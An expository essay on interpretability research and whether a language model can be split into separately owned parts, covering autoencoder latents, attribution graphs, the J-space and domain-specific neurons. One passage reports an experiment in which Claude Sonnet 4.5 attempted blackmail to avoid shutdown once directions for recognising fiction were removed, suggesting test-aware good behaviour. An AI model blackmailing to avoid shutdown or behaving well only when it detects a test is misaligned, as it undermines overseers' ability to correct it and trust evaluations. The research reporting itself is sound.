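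A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". In that case nobody would own the concept of New York City, and the owners of those two features would affect it without knowing.

Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers from which training starts. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both runs. For two lists of equal size, that is a Jaccard overlap of 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18. Autoencoders trained with the kind of penalty described above had more latents in common than a newer type did. Still, the overlap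 is low enough that the latents do badly on the test of a clear boundary.

The latents also leave up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but any part that later layers use would have no owner.

### From features to circuits

An owner also has to know what a feature receives from other features and what it passes on. Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to trace these connections for one prompt at a time.

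The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an autoencoder, it has a dictionary of latents, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and every later one. They then replace the model's feed-forward neurons with the transcoder. In a test model with 18 layers, the version with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts in a set that excluded easy cases.

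Half is too few to draw conclusions about any particular prompt, so the second step corrects the imitation. The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from the others, and keep them fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it was meant to reproduce. The corrected imitation then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

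With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product,

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of the first latent and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes to the second. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 2 and w is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the input of a "Texas" latent. A graph of all these effects can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt.

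The researchers therefore prune the graph, removing nodes that have little influence on the output. They can usually remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They tried different amounts of pruning on one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score in the table is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

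| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is small enough for one person to study, but it leaves out about two fifths of what happens. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers group related nodes by hand to make these graphs readable.

### What the graphs explain and what they miss

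Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" latents activating "Texas" latents, which combine with latents for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The model also uses a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

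The researchers then tested the graph on the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened and the "say a capital" group hardly changed. When they replaced "Texas" with latents for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result would suit an owner of the part that handles "which state is this city in?", because changing that part changed the answer as expected and had little effect on the neighbouring part.

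The results for arithmetic were less tidy. To add 36 and 59, the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, then combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled several arithmetic latents when working from text examples alone. They thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They corrected these labels by testing every pair of numbers below 100, but nobody can test a latent about refusing requests that exhaustively.

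These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure of a quarter is rough because what counts as satisfying is a matter of judgement.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. An error node feeds into the rest of the graph, but the graph shows nothing feeding into it, so anyone tracing a cause backwards has to stop there. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in a jumble of misspellings and capital letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. A team responsible for refusals would need to understand how the model handles prompts like this.

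Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they hide other causes of the model's output. Given a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model picked answer B, 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because it drew on the token B, but not why it drew on that token instead of A or C. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces what causes attention in a single run of the original model, without a replacement model.

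A circuit for one prompt is still a poor candidate for ownership, because a company would have to assign a new one for every question. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated connections that hold for all prompts, but these suffered from interference. Because all the latents read and write the same residual stream, latents that are never active together can still have strong calculated connections. Most of the connections became understandable when the researchers kept only the 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model that are active on two-digit addition. This group is perhaps the closest thing in their results to a self-contained part, but it covers one narrow skill in a small model, and the researchers found it by choosing the skill first.

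Predictions from the graphs also get worse farther from a change. One layer after the change, the corrected copy and the original model respond similarly, but the differences grow over later layers. The owner of a feature could therefore predict a change's effects on nearby parts much better than its effects on parts further on.

### A channel that many parts share

The residual stream connects everything in a transformer, but the model may use some parts of it differently from others. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of the stream's contents has a special role. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes share a limited workspace.

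To find this part, the researchers measured how a small change in the stream at each layer affects the words the model produces at that point or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gave them one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the stream in the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "France" then or later. The J-space is the part of the stream's contents that a few of these directions can describe. They named it after the Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change used in the calculation.

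The J-space is small but has broad effects. In the middle layers, about 25 of its directions are active at once, and they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. Feed-forward blocks amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but do not similarly amplify the directions that single neurons write. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

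Removing the strongest J-space directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its accuracy on questions that need several steps of silent reasoning to near zero at the heaviest setting. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

At least for large language models, this is stronger evidence for the essay on internal interfaces than the duplicate adders were against it. The channel has a common format, and people can read much of it because its entries correspond to words. The interface is narrow in the number of messages it holds.

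Many parts may depend on each message in the J-space. The owner of "France" writes one message that the parts for capitals, currencies and continents can all read, and nobody has a list of the parts that read it. The J-space therefore has the same weakness as Parnas's shared tables.

Parts also compete for a small shared channel. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, and when a list switched from animals to colours, the animals soon disappeared. If one team retrained its part to write more to the J-space, it might push out something that another team's part needed, and neither team would find the cause by examining its own part.

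A local edit can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did so in 180 trials. When they removed the J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail 13 times. They were looking for this effect because they suspected that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. A team that owned the concept of fiction and edited it for another purpose would have had less reason to check for blackmail.

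The J-space acts as a hub, but most of the model's processing bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues write that they have no evidence that this other processing consists of separate modules with specific functions.

### Building or cutting cleaner parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network through a second network. Two other lines of research work directly with the original network's weights. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

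For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it, holding everything else at its average value. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In its circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

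An owner could write a short, checkable description of the quotation-mark circuit, which is more than the attribution graphs usually allow. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At equal size, models with sparser weights were also less capable. Finding small circuits for chosen tasks also doesn't show that the whole model divides into such circuits without overlap.

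Parameter decomposition starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Braun and colleagues, in the 2025 work that also introduced the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, proposed writing all the network's weights as a sum of parts:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains a set of parts that must add up to the network's original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be necessary for any one input. The method is called "attribution-based" because it estimates which parts matter for an input from how quickly the network's output changes as its weights change.

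This method treats each weight as a sum of contributions from different parts, which gives it an advantage over the masks of Csordás and colleagues. A mask can't split a shared weight, so it assigns the whole weight to every function that uses it. With this method, a weight of 0.5 could consist of 0.7 from one part and −0.2 from another, so two teams could each own a definite share. The shares still act together when both parts are needed, but each owner would at least know which numbers to edit.

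*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the estimates with a more direct check. Its method uses smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix, and predicts how necessary each piece is for each input. During training, it randomly weakens the pieces it predicts are unnecessary and penalises any change in the output. In effect, training repeats the test of separate change thousands of times. Both papers used toy networks whose correct parts the researchers already knew, and recovering those parts is much easier than dividing a commercial language model.

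### The complex-systems objection

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the search for mechanisms inside large networks is misguided because these networks are complex systems. They have countless weak connections among a huge number of components, and their behaviour comes from the whole system. By analogy, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

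The commentary adds an argument from compression. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. Short explanations keep the general pattern but leave out the rare cases, where the danger often lies.

It also cites past results from Google DeepMind. Researchers there spent months finding the components that handle one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

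The argument from compression is weaker against divided ownership than against a single explanation. Nobody could describe a laptop in a paragraph either, but dividing it means nobody has to. Each owner's part still needs a short description, and whether it has one depends on the weak connections between parts. Simon's systems can be divided because the weak links between subsystems have little effect in the short run. But many negligible effects may add up to a large one, and the growing errors in the attribution graphs suggest that something like this happens in language models. The jumbled request for password-stealing software also closely fits the point about rare cases.

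Researchers in the field accept much of the premise. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath write on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, that AI models are complex systems, and compare studying them to biology. Lindsey and colleagues make the same comparison, and present their circuits as proof that particular mechanisms exist, without claiming a complete account. The comparison is a fair reply to the charge that there is nothing to find, since biologists have learned a great deal about cells and organs even though bodies are complex systems too. It is weaker support for dividing a model among owners, because a specialist in one organ regularly has to deal with the effects of the others.

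The AI Frontiers commentary recommends working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons. The J-space method partly follows that advice, since it starts from the words a model might say and doesn't need a complete list of features. It has also had practical uses. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model left them out of its answer without comment, and the J-space showed that it had identified them as fake. The commentary's claim that interpretability has brought roughly no returns now looks too harsh. But the J-space was useful there as a way to monitor a shared channel, which doesn't require anyone to own a part.

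### Millions of features, few departments

Suppose a company wanted to divide the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary among 100 teams. Each team would receive 120,000. If it took five minutes to check what a latent does, checking them all would take a million hours, or about a year of work for 500 people. That would cover one layer of one model. Other language models can label the latents much faster, but the labels alone aren't enough to determine which latents belong together.

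Latents can be grouped by direction, since those with similar directions tend to have related meanings. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is near one for Alcatraz, and latents for diseases are near latents for vaccines. Some of these neighbourhoods have visible clusters, but the one around inner conflict runs from weighing trade-offs to guilt without a clean break. The immunology neighbourhood also includes legal immunity, which a medical team would be unlikely to want to own.

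The other way is to group latents that work together, which divides them differently. "Texas" and "say a capital" work together when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but "say a capital" would be just as necessary for a question about the capital of France. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group latents automatically, by direction and by connections, but found no automatic method that produced all the groups they needed.

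The researchers had to group latents by hand because the right group can change with the prompt. When the model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents for the word "digital" belonged together only because the word starts with a D. In a question about digital cameras, the first letter would be irrelevant and the differences between the three might matter. A team for technology and a team for spelling would both have a claim to these latents, and the list of latents doesn't determine which team should own them.

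## Do large language models keep separate neurons for separate domains?

A company might try to divide a model into parts larger than single latents, with one for each domain its departments already handle, such as mathematics, computer code, medicine and Chinese. If a dense language model used separate neurons for each domain, a department could take charge of its own neurons and leave the rest alone.

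Two studies from August 2026 looked for domain-specific neurons in large language models, and their results seem to contradict each other. Han, Andreas and colleagues report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that large models keep language and three kinds of reasoning largely separate, much as the human brain does. Armstrong and colleagues found separate neurons for languages and for code, but none for academic subjects.

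### Finding the neurons behind one task

Han and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To test one neuron directly, a researcher could run the model on the first prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much the model's prediction shifts from "are" towards "is". But the largest model in the study has about 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so testing them all this way would take about 2.5 million runs for every pair of prompts.

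Attribution patching estimates all of those results at once. It gives neuron i the score

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the first prompt, zᵢ′ is its activation on the second, and L is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The last term is the rate at which L changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and raising it by 1 raises L by 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that drops from 5 to 0 between the prompts but has no influence on the verb scores zero. The formula assumes that effects grow in a straight line, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring neurons by ablation.

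A neuron also scores zero if the model needs it equally for both prompts. If a neuron detects the end of a subject and prepares the model for a verb, for example, it would respond the same way to one key or several. The method therefore finds the neurons that represent the difference between two problems and omits those that serve both equally. It also records activations only at the last token before the answer, so it misses neurons that act only on earlier words. Both choices probably make tasks look more separate than they would if the method found every neuron they need.

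### Language and reasoning in six large models

Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each domain corresponds to a brain network that neuroscientists have identified.

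For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. But the 12.9 per cent overlap within a domain is low for a single part, with two tasks sharing fewer than a quarter of their top neurons. An owner of "language" who listed the top neurons for subject-verb agreement would miss most of those for a typical task elsewhere in the domain.

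In the ablation experiments, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, which has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain, in percentage points.

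| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains when this domain's neurons are disturbed | Loss in this domain when other domains' neurons are disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate of the four. The results for social reasoning also suggest separation, but the differences are not statistically significant. Formal reasoning dominates the average of 25.9 because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19.

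The size of these losses depends heavily on how the neurons are disturbed. An activation from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with each neuron held at its average value. The loss within a domain fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were below one point, so the damage was still concentrated within the domain. But the model evidently keeps most of its physical reasoning in other neurons, because losing the top neurons for one physical task made it get only 2 per cent more of the other physical questions wrong.

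### How much depends on the cutoff

No feature of the network makes 0.1 per cent the right cutoff. Han and colleagues tried others, with the results below. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Points lost, same domain | Points lost, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
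| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists of neurons capture more of an ability, but they also include more neurons that other domains use. At 5 per cent, the overlap within a domain is only 1.4 times the overlap between domains, and disturbing one domain's neurons lowers scores in the others by almost 17 points. A company would have to choose between a small part that is fairly separate and a larger part that covers more of the domain but is less separate from the rest.

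### Could the tasks themselves explain the grouping?

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and prompt formats, which might be enough to group them. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but hardly any of the others. It usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers also measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning, and none of their four measures grouped the tasks by domain as well as the neurons did.

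These checks make it unlikely that prompt wording explains the whole result, but they compare only the prompts, not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks and many code tasks end in a number, and the method uses only the token just before the answer. Some of the neurons these tasks share may therefore simply help the model produce numbers.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for tasks testing form overlapped little with the others or with each other, so the researchers found no single region for language.

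However, when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, circuits for tasks about form did better on other form tasks than on reasoning tasks, and circuits for reasoning did better on other reasoning tasks than on form tasks. Two circuits can thus do similar work with mostly different components, which describes the low overlaps in Han's results better than the word "modular" does.

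Han and colleagues suggest that training separates the domains to prevent interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require deduction, an understanding of motives and a sense of where a bullet could have gone, all at once. If the same neurons handled all three, the calculations would interfere with each other, and improving one during training would damage the others. In the toy models of superposition, features that often occurred together similarly tended to end up where they didn't interfere. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that the separation can arise without a need to save energy, which is one proposed reason for specialisation in the brain.

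### Languages and school subjects in three smaller models

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by how active they are in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. One set of domains was exam questions in four areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other was English, Spanish and Chinese text and computer code.

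They defined a neuron's domain share as its average activation in one domain divided by the total over all four domains:

share(d) = M(d) / Σ M(d′),

where M(d) is the average size of the activation in domain d, ignoring its sign. If a neuron averages 6 on Chinese, 2 on Spanish, 1 on English and 1 on code, its share for Chinese is 6/10, or 60 per cent. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for each domain. The researchers set aside the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, because disabling these harms everything.

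No neuron in any of the models had a share above 60 per cent for an academic subject, and 99 per cent of neurons had a share below 39 per cent. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 60 per cent.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the models' activations, still identified a question's subject area more than 85 per cent of the time. Information can be easy to read from a network without having its own neurons. Suppose that 400 neurons are each slightly more active on biology than on physics, with averages of 1.1 and 1.0, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on one neuron would be right 52 per cent of the time, while a guess based on the sum of all 400 would be right 84 per cent of the time. Yet each neuron is almost as active on physics as on biology, so nobody could detach the neurons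 used for biology without also taking those used for physics.

### What the damage matrix shows

To test whether the neurons were necessary, Armstrong and colleagues disabled the 2 per cent with the highest share for each domain by setting their activations to zero, then measured the effect on every domain. They subtracted the effect of disabling the same number of random neurons. The resulting damage matrix has a row for each set of disabled neurons and a column for each domain tested. If the domains use separate neurons, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, which shows the effect on each domain of disabling its own neurons.

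The models did keep separate neurons for languages and code. The researchers measured damage as the increase in a model's average prediction error, in nats. An increase of 1 nat means the model gives the correct next token about 1/2.7 of its earlier probability. Disabling the neurons for one of these domains raised the error on that domain by an average of 1.82 nats in the smallest model, 2.19 in the middle one and 3.37 in the largest. The average change on the other domains was within 0.06 nats of zero in every model. In Mistral-7B, disabling the Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which makes the correct token several thousand times less probable, and raised the error on English by 0.013.

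This is the cleanest separation the studies so far have found in an ordinary trained network. It may have more to do with producing a language than understanding it, because the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where a model prepares its choice of words. English and code neurons were spread more evenly across the layers.

The evidence on subjects is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrix for subjects flat, but disabling a subject's neurons reduced average accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 in that subject, depending on the model, and by 0.031 to 0.076 in other subjects. The paper says the ratio of the first loss to the second did not exceed 2.4 in any model, but these ranges imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one of them.

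Han and colleagues treat their ratio of 3.9 for physical reasoning as evidence of modularity. The two papers therefore differ more in their conclusions than in some of their numbers. The averages may be inflated, though, because disabling the neurons for elementary science hurts performance in every subject.

The paper also shows that a low overlap proves little by itself, because choosing neurons that prefer one domain to the others almost guarantees lists that don't overlap. The four language lists had almost no neurons in common, with a Jaccard overlap below 0.003. The subject lists were nearly as distinct, at 0.016 or less, yet the researchers concluded that no separate parts lay behind them.

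### How both results can hold

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Four subject areas; three languages and code |
| Size of the models | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Basis for choosing a neuron | Estimated effect on the answer | Average activity in the domain |
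| Neurons chosen | 0.1% for each task | 2% for each domain |
| Main form of ablation | Values from a problem with a different answer | Zero |

The choice of domains probably matters most. Domains can be defined by subject or by kind of reasoning, and a single exam question can call for several kinds of reasoning. A biomedical question about blood pressure, for example, might need grammar, arithmetic and some physics. Even if a model had separate neurons for each of these, biomedical questions would activate all of them, and so would questions in other subjects.

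The method of choosing neurons may also miss some specialized ones. Armstrong and colleagues ignore the sign of an activation, so a neuron that averages +1 on biology and −1 on physics has the same share for both, even though its average activation differs between them. They acknowledge that methods based on a neuron's effects might find more specialized neurons.

Studies of language neurons confirm that how neurons are identified matters. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 63 and 72 per cent of the neurons it identified for English have a negative average activation on English text. A method that selects only neurons with positive activations would miss them. Le and Li, in *CRANE* (2026), define a language's neurons by how much disturbing them harms the model's performance in that language compared with others.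 According to Armstrong and colleagues, Le and Li found that neurons chosen by an earlier activity-based method scored close to zero on this test.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Han's smallest model has more than three times as many parameters as Armstrong's largest, and GPT-2 failed to separate kinds of reasoning, which suggests that ability matters. Armstrong and colleagues report that damage on the diagonal grew with size, but their three models came from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not be the cause. Running each method on the other study's models and domains would do more to resolve the disagreement than further debate about what "modular" means.

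### An explanation that rests on a presumption

Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate neurons form only for domains whose training data uses different tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on one leaves the neurons for the other largely unchanged. Biology and physics questions share most of their words, so training adjusts the same neurons for both.

This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't vary any model's training data. They support it with results on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the difference from disabling random neurons in brackets.

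| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

Disabling the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10 points and barely changed the other models' scores. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics each model saw in training, but they presume those amounts without giving measurements, so the explanation can't be checked. The test also used only 150 problems, and disabling random neurons seemed to raise Qwen's score by more than 5 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

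Disabling the neurons chosen for code has a much larger effect, seriously harming performance on mathematics in all three models. Part of this may be because programs and worked solutions both contain many digits and symbols.

### The owner of code also holds mathematics

A company that assigned Mistral-7B's code neurons to a software team would also have given that team much of the model's mathematical ability. The team could release a change that improved results on programming problems without noticing that it had made the model worse at arithmetic. The damage matrix would not have revealed the problem because it had no column for mathematics, and a group of neurons can look separate from every domain tested yet still overlap with one that was left out.

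Han and colleagues avoid this surprise by placing arithmetic and code in one domain, formal reasoning, where the two share many neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined the sharing more closely in three Llama models. They gave the models the same sums as plain symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and looked for neurons in the later layers that mattered in all three forms.

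The 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when every feed-forward neuron in those layers except these shared ones was held at its average value. Disabling the shared neurons ruined performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Earlier layers and attention remained intact throughout, so the shared neurons were far from doing the arithmetic alone.

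Even if one team owned all of these neurons, it would be difficult to assign a repair. The smallest of the three models solved 73 per cent of multiplication problems written as code but only 21 per cent written as symbols. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one form but not the other, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the same neurons serve both forms but receive different activity. But the copied activations may have carried the finished answer, which is already readable in those layers. If they are right, the arithmetic team would receive complaints about errors caused by an earlier part of the network that it doesn't own.

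### The neurons without an owner

Most neurons would not belong to any domain. Han's 46 task lists would cover at most 4.6 per cent of a model's feed-forward neurons even if no two lists shared a neuron. Armstrong's four language lists cover at most 8 per cent. Both studies leave attention out of their lists. The model still uses the remaining neurons, and many probably perform computations that every domain needs.

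*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides Qwen models into 10, 15 or 20 modules, using an algorithm whose rules require every neuron to belong to exactly one module. The algorithm sorts neurons and texts together so that each module's neurons are as active as possible on that module's texts, and it favors modules of similar size.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, a classifier given the average activity of 20 modules could tell which of seven kinds of task a text belonged to about 81 per cent of the time. This is again evidence that the information is decodable, but Yu and colleagues did not disable any neurons to test whether the modules are also detachable.

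Scattered neurons are a smaller obstacle, because an owner can work from a list of them, and engineers can renumber the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes. Armstrong and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into consecutive groups of 128 and found neurons selective for a language or code in every group. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise found language-specific neurons throughout a model, but no single neuron that controls the output language.

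The neurons for Chinese in Mistral-7B are the best candidate for ownership here. Their owner would have an exact list of them, and disabling them would have a large and predictable effect on Chinese and almost none on the other domains tested. But a team that wanted to improve the model's Chinese would have to retrain these neurons, which Armstrong and colleagues did not do. Retraining would change the values the neurons add to the shared residual stream, and the effect of that on other domains is unknown.

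## What the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models do

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, whereas finding the neurons that a dense model uses for Chinese takes an experiment. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model from Alibaba, has 128 experts, and the router selects eight of them to process each token. An engineer can list exactly which weights belong to each expert, but an owner would also need to know what the expert does.

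Researchers have disagreed for several years about what the experts in these models do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) sorts the earlier work into two camps. The DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE papers reported experts that specialise in broad domains such as biology or coding. The Mixtral and OpenMoE papers found that routing follows syntax or token identity, in which case one expert might handle commas in both legal and medical text.

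Both camps mostly counted how often the router selects each expert on text from labelled sources. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral version of this test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 sources and calculated, for each expert and source,

preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens).

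If code makes up 10 per cent of the text and 30 per cent of what an expert receives, that expert's preference for code is 3. Subject specialists would have values near zero for most sources and very high values for one or two. A few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers, but most values were close to 1.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust such counts. Researchers choose the labels in advance, and the labels are coarse. A label also covers a whole document, while the router chooses experts token by token, so the story in a mathematical word problem counts as mathematics. A count also records that an expert ran, but not how much it added to the layer's output.

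### The same experts for every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took account of the router's weights and still found almost no division by subject. It tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts per layer, eight active) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts, six active, plus two that run on every token) on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The paper grouped MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, such as chemistry, mathematics, and business and law.

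For each domain, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the top experts, with the list as long as the number of experts the model runs on one token. The average Jaccard overlap between two domains' lists was about 0.87 in all three models. At that overlap, two lists of eight share about seven and a half experts. Two random lists of eight from 64 would share one expert on average, for an overlap of about 0.07.

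The researchers call the experts that rank near the top across domains a "standing committee". To be a candidate, an expert must be on more than 80 per cent of the domains' lists. The committee has one to five members, which are the candidates that best combine a high average rank with little variation in rank. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts receive 70.5 per cent of the routing weight.

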